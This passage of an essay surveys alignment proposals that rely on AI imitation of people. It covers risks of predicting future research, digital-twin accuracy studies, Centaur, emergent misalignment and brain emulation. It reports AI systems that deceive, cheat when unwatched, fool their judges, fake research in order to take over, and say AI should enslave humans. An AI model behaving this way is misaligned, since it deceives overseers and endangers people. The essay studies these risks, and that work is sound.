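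If the model extrapolates badly, the essay will repeat what Wentworth already thinks. If it extrapolates very well, and AI is on course to take over before 2050, it will predict the takeover too. The most likely text under his name is then whatever that AI would write, which would presumably help it take over. A useful model has to extrapolate beyond today's research but not as far as the takeover. Wentworth doesn't know how wide this range of ability is, or whether it is wide enough to be useful.

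He thinks near dates are probably much safer than distant ones. For example, if the model gives AI a 3 per cent chance of taking over each year, an essay dated one year ahead has a 3 per cent chance of coming from a world that AI controls. For an essay dated 24 years ahead, the chance is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52 per cent. But the nearer essay will contain less new research.

Hubinger and colleagues tried some requests of this kind on versions of GPT-3.5, a language model far weaker than today's. When they gave it the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there is no single solution. When they presented the same title as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, it claimed a full solution and described the report's contents, but gave no solution. This output fit the prompt, which had asked for a document that claims to solve alignment.

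They also asked a version of the model whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. It often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates, though it might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100. It also accepted a report of snow in New York in July. The researchers tentatively concluded that the model treated text about the future as fiction. Asking such a model about 2050 is fairly safe, but it returns what a present-day writer would imagine. Developers could probably correct this by training on texts in order of date, or by labelling every text with its date and web address, but Wentworth's warning applies more as the correction improves.

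A user can't avoid the problem by asking for an essay from a world where AI is under control, because the model will still predict what would follow that prompt in text from the real world. One reader objected that novels are full of other worlds. Wentworth replied that people in our world wrote those novels, and they don't know what a researcher in a safer world would discover. To get that researcher's essay, someone would have to change the model's internal picture of the world. Researchers had done this for simple facts, but Wentworth didn't think they could do it for something as complicated as a world in which AI never takes over.

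### What a good future costs in bits

Wentworth measures the difficulty in bits. An outcome with probability p requires −log₂ p bits, so each halving of the probability adds one bit. If the model's probability that humanity survives advanced AI is 1 in 32, a good future requires 5 bits, because 2⁵ is 32. If the probability is one in a million, it requires about 20. He argues that imitating humans can safely supply only a few bits, so it mainly helps when people are already close to solving the problem.

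Futures in which AI does not take over tend to be strange when they are very unlikely. If their total probability is 1 in 32, most of them might be ones in which researchers carried on working and eventually succeeded. If it is one in a million, ordinary success might have a probability of only one in ten million, while nuclear wars and asteroids that end AI research account for the other nine in ten million. If a laboratory then altered the model to predict a future without an AI takeover, and let it fill in the rest, nine times out of ten it would get a ruined world in which few people were writing about alignment. The laboratory would have to specify the future it wanted in much more detail, and it may not know which details matter.

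Hubinger and colleagues describe a related danger that arises even when the model isn't predicting the future. The model must assign some probability to a superintelligent AI already existing, perhaps in a secret project. Such an AI could publish what looks like excellent alignment research to manipulate people who read the model's predictions. The more impressive the work a laboratory asks for, the more likely it is that an AI wrote it. They compare this to chess, where an exceptionally strong game from 1990 was probably between exceptional humans, but one from 2022 almost certainly involved a computer.

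Let q be the probability the model gives to such an AI existing and faking the work, and p the probability that people would produce the work themselves. If both are small, the chance that the work comes from the AI is about

q / (q + p).

The table assumes that q is 1 in 10,000.

| Chance that people would produce the work | Cost in bits | Chance that the AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 1 per cent |
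| 1 in 10,000 | 13.3 | 50 per cent |
| 1 in a million | 19.9 | 99 per cent |

With these numbers, a laboratory should stay well below 13 bits. A model's predictions can be dangerous even if the model itself is not superintelligent. Hubinger and colleagues point out that nobody should trust a human researcher who was doing his best to act like a malign superintelligence.

They conclude that, unless someone finds a way around the problem, using a predictor this way is safe only if people were already going to be safe. A reader of Wentworth's argument thought the most pessimistic numbers were unjustified. Wentworth replied that the model's confidence matters more than ours, and that a model able to predict research decades ahead would probably also make a confident prediction about whether AI takes over. Another reader pointed out that people would act on the essay, so the future the model predicts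 would depend on its output.

The argument is a convincing warning against asking for a finished solution in one step. It is a much weaker objection to asking for an ordinary day's work from an ordinary researcher, because such work is not improbable. Wentworth himself says that if someone had a human-level language model next month and couldn't delay its release, they should ask it for alignment research. He says they should start with research dated not far in the future, and read each result before asking for more.

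### Repeating the same day

One reader suggested predicting only one day at a time, which leaves little time for AI to take over. In this plan, the simulated researcher wakes up on the same morning again and again. She remembers none of her earlier simulated days, but finds a written record of what she did in them. The laboratory can also occasionally ask the real researcher how she would react, and correct the model if it is wrong.

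Hubinger and colleagues argue that the notes create a problem, because a year of research is even less likely to appear overnight than over a year. A powerful AI may be the best explanation for the notes, so the model may predict what that AI would write next. The model might eventually infer, correctly, that a model like itself wrote them, but this would still be dangerous because it might predict that such a model is misaligned.

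They therefore prefer many short runs side by side, with no run given another's results. This is only possible if people can divide the research into independent pieces, and adding runs can add risk. If each run independently has a 1-in-1,000 chance of predicting a deceptive AI, the chance that at least one of 1,000 runs does so is about 63 per cent. The risk doesn't grow like this if the model already assigns deceptive AI a clearly high or low probability and only the laboratory is unsure which, because then the runs are either all safe or all dangerous.

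An upload could repeat the day without this problem, because the laboratory could tell her who wrote the notes and she could keep reading. A model that only predicts text has to infer who wrote them to predict what comes next, and the correct inference is that an AI did.

### Improbable but easy conditions

Another reader doubted that improbability is a good measure of how demanding a request is for a model. Suppose someone tells the model which of the next 20 days in a city will be wet and which dry, with wet and dry equally likely each day. The chance of that exact sequence is 1 in 1,048,576, or 20 bits of improbability, about the same as for a one-in-a-million escape from AI takeover. But some sequence has to happen, and the model was trained on thousands like it.

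The reader proposed that a laboratory could use this by choosing weather that keeps certain voters at home on election day, so that politicians who favour very strict AI regulation win. The laboratory could then ask what alignment researchers in that world write. Each day's weather would be ordinary, but the combined weather would make a dangerous AI less likely.

The reader also saw how this could fail. Someone who finds ten coins on a table, all heads, will conclude that somebody arranged them, not that a 1-in-1,024 accident happened. A model might similarly infer that an AI was controlling the weather, depending on whether an AI would have had a reason to produce that particular sequence. If the model gives a probability of one in a billion to an AI that could and would produce it, chance is still about a thousand times more likely to be the explanation. The plan therefore works best with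 conditions that nobody would want to arrange, but the laboratory picks its conditions for their useful effects, which an AI might want too.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest more drastic conditions, such as a disaster that destroys chip factories, or a nuclear war that some alignment researchers survive. These events are not very unlikely, and they would give the simulated researchers a long time to work without the risk that somebody builds AI. The limit in the table still applies, because an AI that already existed could fake the news of the war. A model with more knowledge of politics than its users might also assign the war a much lower probability than they do.

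Training only on older text would lower the limit, since the model would assign a lower probability to superintelligence already existing. But the model would also have less knowledge. Hubinger and colleagues also consider removing all AI-written text from the training data, but an AI could still influence the data by persuading humans to write certain things. Their most modest suggestion is to ask only for what humans would probably produce. They expect developers to need other methods for abilities far above the human level.

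### Learning for months

The safest request is therefore for the researcher as she is now. But she doesn't know how to solve alignment, and may need years of study to find out. People can do this because they learn continually. According to *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, most current AI systems don't keep improving as people do, and a language model normally doesn't remember what someone explained to it in an earlier conversation.

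In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), Steven Byrnes argues that a system can't acquire the ability to keep learning through imitation. He imagines an imitation that watches another program learn the Atari game *Breakout* by trial and error, from its first random moves until it plays well. Developers then freeze the imitation's adjustable numbers and have it produce one move after another. Byrnes doesn't expect it to keep improving as the original program would.

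The original improves by changing its own weights over millions of steps. The imitation's weights are fixed, so the temporary activity inside its network would have to represent everything the original would have learned. Byrnes accepts that a network can imitate a few steps of learning in this way, and he thinks a language model might one day match what a group of human geniuses could do in a minute. He does not think it could match what they would do in a century, when they would invent whole new sciences.

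Byrnes's disagreement with Cole Wyeth began in 2025, in a discussion of one of Wyeth's proposals that relied on Cohen and Hutter's argument. Byrnes raised the example of AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself. He asked what would happen if developers stopped it at a chess rating of 2,500, about grandmaster level, and trained an imitation on records of its progress from beginner to that point. Could the imitation continue to 3,500 by itself? A player rated 2,500 would score, on average, only about 0.3 per cent of the points against one rated 3,500. Wyeth agreed that present methods would fail, but he thought a future imitation could succeed if it had the same access to a chess simulator as AlphaZero and played about as many games.

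Byrnes claims that the same is true of people. A language model can imitate someone who knows no category theory (a branch of mathematics) or someone who has studied it for a month. He doesn't think it can imitate the month of learning in a way that would also work for a subject nobody has invented yet.

In another thought experiment, developers remove all linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, from a model's training data, then include several textbooks on the subject in its prompt. Byrnes predicts that the model could not answer difficult new questions or take the subject further. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which in turn requires knowing what a matrix is. A language model passes each word through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can build only on the ones before it. Byrnes thinks there are too few layers to get from nothing to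 eigenvectors, and the model has to start again with every word it writes. He notes that nobody had done this experiment.

A commenter replied that the model could write notes for itself. Once it had worked out what a matrix is, it could write a short explanation that its early layers could easily use. The model could then start from that explanation when producing later words, so the fixed number of layers would no longer limit how far it could go. Byrnes answered that the notes are just more textbook, and having a textbook is different from having learned what is in it. If a student could send her notes back in time, her younger self would still need the weeks of study to understand them.

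It is hard to say who is right without the experiment. The commenter agreed that current models are bad at this and was unsure that training on text would ever teach it. The commenter thought reinforcement learning could teach it, but inefficiently, and that developers might end up needing other methods of continual learning. If training on text is not enough, success with other methods would not help people who want to rely on imitation alone.

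The same problem affects the plan to repeat one day. In a related discussion, Byrnes imagined capable adults from a century before linear algebra who each get one hour to work on it and leave notes for the next person. He expects them to fail however many there are, because nobody can absorb the earlier discoveries in an hour and still have time to add to them. A full day would help, but some ideas take months to understand. Davidad foresaw this difficulty for uploads that cannot form memories.

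### What happens when the imitation keeps learning

Developers could let the imitation keep learning during use. Byrnes thinks this would solve the problem of ability, but the argument for safety would no longer apply. Cohen and Hutter argue that an advanced imitation is safe, and this system would be partly an imitation and partly the product of whatever drives its later learning.

He gives the example of a program that learns *Pac-Man* by copying people who are always kind to the ghosts, so at first it is kind to them too. If it then learns by trying to increase its score, it will quickly start eating the ghosts, because that earns points.

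An AI that works alone for a long time also has to decide which of its new ideas to learn from. If it learns from whatever seems right, Byrnes expects its mistakes to build up until its thinking goes badly wrong. If it learns from whatever passes some test of success, he expects the test to shape its behaviour more and more. Human records would make up only a tenth of its training after nine years if it learned as much each year as it had originally learned from them.

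Someone who discussed this with Byrnes was more hopeful, arguing that people interpret new experiences through values they already have, and often notice when success at a task has stopped serving those values. An AI that started with a good character might do the same, especially if developers repeated the training that gave it that character. Byrnes replied that such training relies on what the model learned from human text, for example that people who promise to be honest usually are. The further the model moves from that text, the less reason there is to expect the training to work. A separate AI that never changes could judge the model's behaviour, but the model might learn to fool the judge if it were under strong pressure to satisfy it.

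This is a strong argument against adding an arbitrary learning method to an imitation and assuming the result is still safe. It doesn't show that every learning method would make an imitation unsafe, since most people learn for decades and stay decent.

### Wyeth's answer

Wyeth replied that he had never meant to add a separate learning method. He wants to train the system only to imitate people, but to do so over much longer periods. People learn during those periods, so an accurate imitation has to learn as they do. If the researcher would reject an idea after a failed experiment, the imitation should reject it too. The system would change while in use, but those changes would be part of the imitation.

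Byrnes came to accept that this could work in principle if developers had a family of learning methods that included the one the human brain uses. Imitation would then only have to find the right member of the family. But he thinks this is impractical. Even ambitious searches for learning methods choose among possibilities that take only about 100 bits to specify, about as much information as a dozen characters of text, and a complete learning program is vastly longer. He also thinks the only practical way to find out what a method will have learned after millions of steps is to run it for that long. In his view, building a program that learns like a human requires working out how the human brain learns and building that.

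Wyeth sees no reason in principle why imitation couldn't find the method. He grants that an imitation would first need a good system for continual learning, but expects developers of ordinary AI to need one too. If AI never learns to cope with unfamiliar problems, it will be much less dangerous, and if it does, he doesn't see why imitations should be far behind.

Byrnes persuasively replies that AI in general could become very good at unfamiliar problems even if imitations did not. If nobody had ever played Go, an imitation would have no games to copy, but AlphaZero could still have learned by playing against itself. Wyeth allows that AI systems might begin to improve themselves before anyone can imitate people faithfully enough.

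Byrnes also asked why Wyeth would want anything more complicated if the imitation worked. He suggested that a laboratory could run a million copies of one person at a hundred times human speed and have them work on the problem. Wyeth answered that it may be hard to imitate somebody faithfully for a thousand years, and that nobody knows what a faithful imitation would do by then, since no human has lived that long. He thought shorter runs in parallel would be powerful, but presumably much less capable than other AI that is easier to build. He also wanted a way to go beyond human intelligence eventually.

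The two men disagree mainly about whether training on records of a person can find the way that person learns. Records of a researcher's work show what she concluded each week, but many learning methods could lead to the same conclusions for a few months and then to different ones. Wyeth's brain recordings would provide more evidence about which method is right, but might not settle the question. If an upload's scan captures the rules by which her brain changes, the upload will learn as she does without anyone having to infer those rules from her behaviour. It could then make discoveries and still be a copy of her, although its values might drift as hers would.

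### Research by existing AI systems

AI systems already do a lot of research work, but their record is only indirect evidence about imitation. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. In mathematics, where a computer can often check the answer, AI systems have had more success with new problems.

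We can't infer from either record what a pure imitation could do, because developers also use reinforcement learning to train leading language models. If such a model makes a discovery, the ability may have come from the reinforcement learning. A model may also fail where a more faithful imitation of a good researcher would have succeeded, because the researcher might have noticed that the result was weak.

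Much useful research may not require the kind of learning Byrnes means. When a commenter mentioned that models can now do programming tasks that take a human eight hours, Byrnes replied that the models have read so much code that they don't need to learn anything new. A person who had spent a hundred years reading code, he said, could do those tasks by combining things she already knew. Another commenter thought AI might be able to automate AI research in this way, because many easy improvements remain and the necessary concepts already exist.

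A frozen imitation might therefore find results that no human has found, as long as they follow from ideas that humans already have. It could check proofs, look for flaws in a safety plan, or try a known method on a new model. Nobody knows how much of alignment research is work of this kind. If solving alignment requires an idea as new as the concept of a matrix once was, a frozen imitation will probably not be enough.

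Researchers could test this more directly than they have. They could train a model only to predict human text, with everything connected to some important idea removed, and see whether the model can find the idea on its own or build on it after reading an explanation. Byrnes's linear algebra experiment is one version. A version that takes less work would use only text written before a recent discovery, though it would be harder to be sure that the text contained no hint of the discovery.

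## How faithfully trained models imitate people today

Most measurements of how well language models imitate people come from social science, where researchers hope to replace some human participants with simulated ones. They call a model that answers as one particular person a digital twin. These studies mostly copy ordinary American adults answering questionnaires rather than researchers doing alignment work, but they show how well a model can imitate an individual using information collected in a few hours.

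*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes two hypothetical people with similar backgrounds who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. If a model answers 3 for both, it gets their average right but is one point off for each person and misses the difference between them. If it answers 3 and 5, it gets the difference right but is still one point off for each person, and its average is too high. Researchers therefore need to measure averages, individual answers and differences between people separately.

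Language models can be very good at predicting averages across people. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a test covering 70 experiments in which GPT-4 predicted 91 per cent of the variation in average effects, after an adjustment for measurement error. But a laboratory that wants to copy one researcher needs a model that predicts her individual answers, especially where they differ from other people's.

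### Twins made from interviews

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used an AI interviewer to talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, took a personality test, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. They repeated these tests two weeks later. A revised version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model than the original used.

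When the model had a person's interview and answers to other survey questions, it chose the same answer as that person 72.8 per cent of the time. Participants matched their own earlier answers 79.5 per cent of the time. Giving everyone the most common answer would have scored 59.3 per cent, and a model that knew only people's demographic details scored only 60.4 per cent. So the interviews and survey answers gave the model a lot of information about individuals.

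Some of this success came from looking up answers in the interviews. The researchers removed survey questions that closely overlapped with the interview, but the interviews still contained the answers to about one question in ten, and a basis for inferring the answers to roughly four in ten more. For example, a model can infer that a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. This is a legitimate way to predict an answer, but it doesn't require a model of how the student thinks.

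### Why dividing by consistency raises the score

The original 2024 version became known for an accuracy of 85 per cent. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this figure was the agents' accuracy divided by the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers two weeks later, not the share of answers the agents got right. By the same method, the newer result of 72.8 per cent becomes 72.8/79.5, or about 92 per cent.

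If a person changes her mind about a question every week, no model can reliably predict her answer, and it seems unfair to count this against the model. The division is meant to correct for this, but it raises every score, including those of methods that use no information about her. The score for giving everyone the most common answer rises from 59 to 75 per cent, and the score for random guessing rises from 35 to 44 per cent.

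We can instead start from the score for always giving the most common answer and measure how much of the gap to the person's own consistency the model closes. Opus 5.5 closes 13.5 points of the 20.2-point gap, or about two thirds. The model given only demographic details closes about a twentieth, even though its score after division is 76 per cent.

A model can match a person's answers more often than she matches her own. Suppose a researcher says yes to a question 80 per cent of the time, at random. Two of her answers will match with a probability of 0.8² + 0.2², or 68 per cent. A model that always says yes will match her 80 per cent of the time, and dividing that by 68 per cent gives it a score of 118 per cent. A perfect imitation, which says yes only as often as she does, would score 100 per cent, so the more rigid and less human model gets the higher score.

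### Twins that lose to the average answer

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, asked 2,058 Americans about 500 questions over several weeks, then gave each person's answers to a language model to create a "twin" of that person. On questions withheld from the model, the twins matched people's answers with an average accuracy of 71.7 per cent, with partial credit for close answers. Random guessing scored 59.2 per cent, and the participants scored 81.7 per cent when they answered the same questions again. The twins' accuracy was therefore nearly 88 per cent of the participants' own.

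Peng and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on that study, then ran 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes, on 1,784 of the same people. The twins' accuracy was 0.748 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same model scored 0.734 with no information about the person and 0.746 with only demographic details such as age, income and politics. Adding the person's answers to hundreds of questions about personality, reasoning and money therefore barely improved accuracy.

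The answers helped the twins more in capturing differences between people. For each outcome, the researchers calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and the participants' answers, which is 1 if the twins track the differences perfectly and 0 if they miss them completely. It averaged 0.197, compared with 0.145 for twins with only demographic details. A correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation between people. The twins' answers also varied less than the humans' on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

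*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) compared the twins with a simple baseline that predicts each person's answer using the average of other people's answers to the same question. The baseline did better in all four datasets. The table includes two of these comparisons, along with the interview study. Accuracy is defined differently in each row, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

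| Test | Model with personal information | Same answer for everyone | Person's own retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey, Park and colleagues | 72.8 | 59.3 | 79.5 |
| Held-back tasks, Toubia and colleagues | 72.7 | 75.6 | 81.6 |
| New studies, Peng and colleagues | 75.8 | 76.9 | not measured |

(The figures in the middle row differ slightly from those above because Ahn and colleagues recalculated them.)

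### What the twins miss about a person

The twins' poor results could mean that people answer partly at random, or that the twins miss something real about them. To find out, Ahn and colleagues used the questions that Toubia's participants had answered twice. They split each answer into four parts:

answer = average answer + personal tendency + specific response + noise.

A personal tendency is a habit, such as generally giving higher ratings than other people. A specific response is a lasting reaction to a particular question, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes coriander. Noise is whatever changes between the two occasions.

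About 6 per cent of the variation around the average answer came from personal tendencies, 55 per cent from specific responses and 39 per cent from noise. The twins recovered only about a tenth of the specific responses, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58 per cent, so the twins missed much that was stable and predictable.

An alignment researcher is probably worth copying largely for her specific responses, such as which proofs she distrusts and which proposals make her uneasy. Her personality may otherwise be ordinary, so a model that gives the usual answer to most questions could sound very much like her and still lack her judgement.

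The interview study's results are more hopeful. Its best twins did much better than guessing the most common answer, and they agreed with the person they imitated more often than with a model that knew nothing about her. The difference may be partly because Opus 5.5 is a better model, though GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than older models in Peng's new studies. The questions probably matter too, since the General Social Survey asks many questions about attitudes, and Ahn and colleagues found that their twins did far better on questions about support for policies than on others. A twin can predict an opinion on one policy from opinions on others, but it has much less relevant information when the question is new.

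This suggests that twins are least reliable for unusual people with unusual problems. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tested whether models could predict people's personalities, also found that predictions often stayed close to what is typical of people, with only limited exceptions. Such a model would make an alignment researcher with rare opinions seem more ordinary than they are.

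### Twins that are too sensible and too trusting

The twins' errors are often systematic. They often didn't make the mistakes that people make, which, as noted earlier, are hard to predict. When Toubia and colleagues asked how many African countries are in the United Nations, 98.8 per cent of the twins gave the right answer, 54, which few people know offhand. When asked whether they would accept a vaccine with a 5 per cent risk of death to prevent a flu with a 10 per cent risk, about 45 per cent of the humans refused, but only 4 per cent of the twins did.

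The twins' values also differed somewhat from the humans'. In Peng's studies, the twins were more likely to believe that people are fair and can be trusted, and more willing to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare. They also tended to treat technology as a safe tool under human control. For example, they were more accepting of hiring by algorithm.

Most of these errors are harmless in a survey, and a laboratory might even welcome a copy that is a little kinder than its original. But too much trust in technology would be a serious fault in a copied alignment researcher, whose job is to notice when technology is not under control. This excess trust probably comes from the model's training text or from later training to be a pleasant assistant. Anthis and colleagues describe a similar problem: GPT-4 trusted other players in a game more than people do, and trusted them even more when told to.

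Newer models may be better in this respect. Park and colleagues found almost no political lean in the twins they made from interviews and surveys. But the twins still acted too rationally in economic games. The interviews and surveys helped the model a lot in predicting what people would say about politics and religion, but not in predicting how they would divide money. On a scale where 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is the worst possible, these twins had an average error of 0.29 in the games, compared with 0.27 for twins given only demographic details and 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone. People's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21.

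### Centaur

Most digital twins use a general language model that reads about a person before answering. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model, Centaur, specifically to imitate human choices. They started with Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, and trained a small set of additional parameters on records of more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments.

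In a typical experiment, a participant repeatedly chooses between two slot machines and sees how much each choice pays. Centaur reads her earlier choices and assigns a probability to each option for her next choice. For participants not included in its training data, its average log loss was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for models psychologists had designed for particular experiments. This means Centaur typically gave a person's actual choice a probability of about 64 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for Llama and 57 per cent for the psychologists' models.

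Centaur also did well when the researchers changed the experiments. It predicted choices in a task about magic carpets after training on a version about spaceships, and in a task with three options after training on similar tasks with two. Its added training included no logical reasoning, but it still did better than Llama there, with a log loss of 1.65 against 1.92. Centaur predicted human players' choices correctly 64 per cent of the time but an artificial player's only 35 per cent of the time, so it had learned something specific to people.

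These results measure how people in general choose, because Centaur learns about a participant only from her choices during the experiment. When Peng and colleagues used Centaur to imitate particular people, it did worse than GPT, possibly because it is built on an older Llama model or because of how they presented the questions.

### Good predictions without the task

Critics argue that Centaur can match people's choices without making them the way people do. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), by researchers at Zhejiang University, tested this on the four tasks where Centaur had done best. The researchers removed the instructions or replaced them with an order to choose the letter J every time. A person who followed that order would behave differently from the original participants, but Centaur kept predicting the original participants' choices, and was more accurate than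 the psychologists' models on all four tasks. When the researchers removed everything except the sequence of choices, Centaur was still more accurate than those models on two tasks.

A possible explanation, from *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, is that people's choices depend on their own earlier choices. Suppose someone repeats her last choice 80 per cent of the time. A model that uses only this habit to predict her choices has a log loss of about 0.50, which is better than the psychologists' average of 0.56, without any information about slot machines or money. But if the machines suddenly started giving electric shocks, she would change her behaviour at once, while the model would still predict an 80 per cent chance that she repeats her last choice.

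The critics' results don't show that Centaur relies only on such habits. It did better with the original instructions than without them, so it was using some information about the task. Following the order to choose J would also have lowered its score, because the recorded participants never received that order. But the tests do show that a good score is weak evidence that a model has understood a task as the participants did.

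The biggest concern for anyone who wants a working copy is that early mistakes can lead to more when the model produces a whole sequence of choices on its own. Binz and colleagues ran Centaur this way in three experiments and found that it behaved much as people do. In one game, for example, its average score was 54.1, compared with 52.8 for people. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), which also tests prediction and generation separately, argues that Centaur isn't yet a reliable substitute for human participants.

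Other critics object to Centaur as a scientific theory. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it predicts behaviour without proposing any mechanism of thought, so it can't become a theory of how people think. The University of Bristol reports that Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist there, and his colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from a human's. A laboratory could ignore the first objection, because an unexplained copy might still do useful research. The second is more worrying, because it suggests that the copy differs from people in ways its training score did not measure.

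### Alienness and unfamiliar situations

Anthis and colleagues call this problem alienness, meaning that a model superficially matches human behaviour but produces it by mechanisms unlike a human's. They give the example of a small network that learned arithmetic in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. It got the right answers using trigonometry, which no human would do. They also cite studies in which models reproduced the broad patterns of human personality but not people's answers to particular questions.

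They treat poor generalisation as a separate problem, since a simulation can be accurate on well-known surveys but fail on new questions or less-studied populations. For example, people tend to keep whatever option someone has preselected for them, and Peng and colleagues found that the twins did this in a famous experiment but not in a new one. The model had probably been trained on descriptions of the famous experiment, and so had learned what psychologists report about people without acquiring people's habits.

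Alien mechanisms matter most in situations nobody has tested, where a model that matches a person's recorded answers may still behave differently from her.

Anthis and colleagues are optimistic that researchers can reduce both problems with better training and testing. They already recommend cautious use of simulations in pilot studies, where a false result does little harm. False results could do much more harm in alignment research.

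### When further training changes the character

Developers rarely stop after training a model to imitate human text, and further training can change far more than they intend. Even training to imitate people better can have mixed results. In one case that Ahn and colleagues examined, extra training on people's survey answers made answers vary almost as much from twin to twin as they did from person to person, but the twins recovered less than half as much of each person's specific responses as before.

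Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, found a more alarming change. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a coding request with code that contains a security flaw, and does not mention the flaw. They then asked the model a selected set of questions unrelated to code, and about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned. For instance, it said that AI should enslave humans, and it gave dangerous advice. The original model gave no such answers.

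Training on the same code did not have this effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a good reason, such as a computer security class, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause it. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) later produced similar changes in other models, including very small ones, by training them on bad medical advice.

One explanation is that the model took on a different human-like character. It has learned from human text that people who secretly sabotage code are often malicious in other ways too. Suppose it starts with a 1 per cent probability that the assistant it is imitating is malicious, and that a malicious assistant would hide a flaw 90 per cent of the time, but a decent one only 5 per cent. After three flawed programs, the probability of malice is 98 per cent. If the user asked for the flaw, both assistants would provide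 it, so the code is no evidence of malice. (Training doesn't literally perform this calculation, but it may have a similar effect.)

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) found some support for this inside a model. A pattern of activity that was strong in the misaligned model was also strong when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters. Increasing this pattern made the model's answers worse, and reducing it made them better. Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour largely reversed the misalignment.

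The other explanation is that the model is not much like a human. A programmer who spent a week writing insecure code would not normally come to believe that machines should enslave humanity, and if she did, she would probably still believe it when asked again. The model trained on insecure code usually gives an acceptable answer and sometimes a terrible one, which suggests a loose collection of habits more than a consistently malicious character.

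Long conversations could help distinguish these explanations. If the model adopts a malicious character 20 per cent of the time and keeps it, about 20 per cent of ten-question conversations should be malicious throughout and the rest should contain no malicious answers. If each answer independently has a 20 per cent chance of being malicious, about 89 per cent of conversations should contain at least one malicious answer, and almost none should be malicious throughout. The evidence from inside the model favours the first explanation, but a pattern associated with villains is far from a whole human character.

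Under either explanation, a laboratory that tries to improve an imitated researcher by training her on new tasks risks changing her character. A few thousand bad examples might replace it with someone else's, or with no particular person's, although she would still write code competently. The experiment is also evidence against Cohen's expectation that an imperfect imitation would keep common sense and ordinary concern for people, at least once developers train it further on bad behaviour. It isn't evidence against a pure imitation of decent people, because their records wouldn't contain thousands of hidden flaws.

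### Whether a safe AI has to be like a human

In a talk in December 2025, Joe Carlsmith said it is plausible that AI systems made by current methods will have strange motives, but he doubted the argument that they will therefore destroy everything people value. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself.

He gives several reasons to expect models to be somewhat human-like. Models learn from an enormous amount of human text, so human ideas of good and bad are available to them when later training shapes their motives. Researchers have also found many patterns inside models that people can understand. Developers have not had much trouble making reasonably well-behaved assistants. He complains that some people treat every strange output as evidence of danger but learn nothing from normal behavior.

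On the other side, he quotes the private reasoning of a model that was deciding whether to cheat on a task. The reasoning kept repeating phrases about illusions and marinade, and included worries that "watchers" might catch the model. He thinks it is reasonable to read this as a sign of an alien mind that might betray people, though he isn't sure how to interpret it.

Carlsmith mainly argues that a system can count as alien even if it behaves strangely in only some unfamiliar situations. It might still behave well in the situations that matter, or its strange behaviour might be harmless. He compares such systems to image-recognition programs, which can be useful even though someone can alter a picture of a gorilla so that the program calls it a school bus, a mistake no human would make. He thinks an AI needs perfect values only if people give it unlimited power. He wouldn't be comfortable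 giving a human that power either, and would prefer AI systems that follow instructions safely and let people correct them.

This is reassuring about AI assistants in general, but less so about imitations, which are appealing because they resemble people a laboratory already trusts. A laboratory could still use an alien imitation that passed its safety tests, but it would then have little reason to prefer it to any other AI that passed them.

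### Measurements that bear on safety

A laboratory can learn little about safety from agreement on average answers, because a model can achieve it without knowing anything about the person it is supposed to copy. Overall accuracy has the same weakness and also hides rare disasters. Specific responses are more informative, particularly on moral questions and on questions where the person disagrees with most people. Laboratories can also learn more from runs in which the model continues from its own actions, and from repeating earlier measurements after further training.

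The economic games may be the most relevant of the existing tests, because they involve real choices that affect other people. In the dictator game, one player decides how to divide some money and the other has no say. But this gives the player only a little power over one stranger, and the twins predicted even these choices poorly.

None of the studies described here tests what an imitation would do with substantial power, or whether it would keep the values of the person it imitates over years. Park's retest came two weeks after the first answers, and Toubia's came a few weeks after. *Identity from the Outside* notes that the interview study compared recorded answers and did not follow people and their twins over time.

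Laboratories could begin to test how closely an imitation's opinions match a person's over time. They could record a researcher's work for two years, train an imitation on the first year, and have it work through the same problems and messages she received in the second. They could compare its opinions with hers at the end. This would test only one year in ordinary conditions.

It is harder to test how an imitation would use power. A laboratory could give it fake opportunities to take control, as the company does in Emma's story. But unless the person it imitates has held that kind of power, the test can show only whether the imitation behaves acceptably, not whether it behaves as she would.

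## How near brain emulation is, and what the attempt would release on the way

Nobody can yet run a faithful copy of any animal's brain, not even a worm's. Schons argues in his 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer* that such a copy needs at least a map of the connections between neurons, accurate models of how the neurons fire, some of the other cells and hormones that influence them, and the changes that activity makes to the connections. He writes that no existing model has all of these. A report of progress may therefore mean that researchers have mapped an animal's brain, that they have built a model that runs, or that they have found that the model behaves like the animal.

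### Worm, fly and mouse

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Working model | What the model reproduces |
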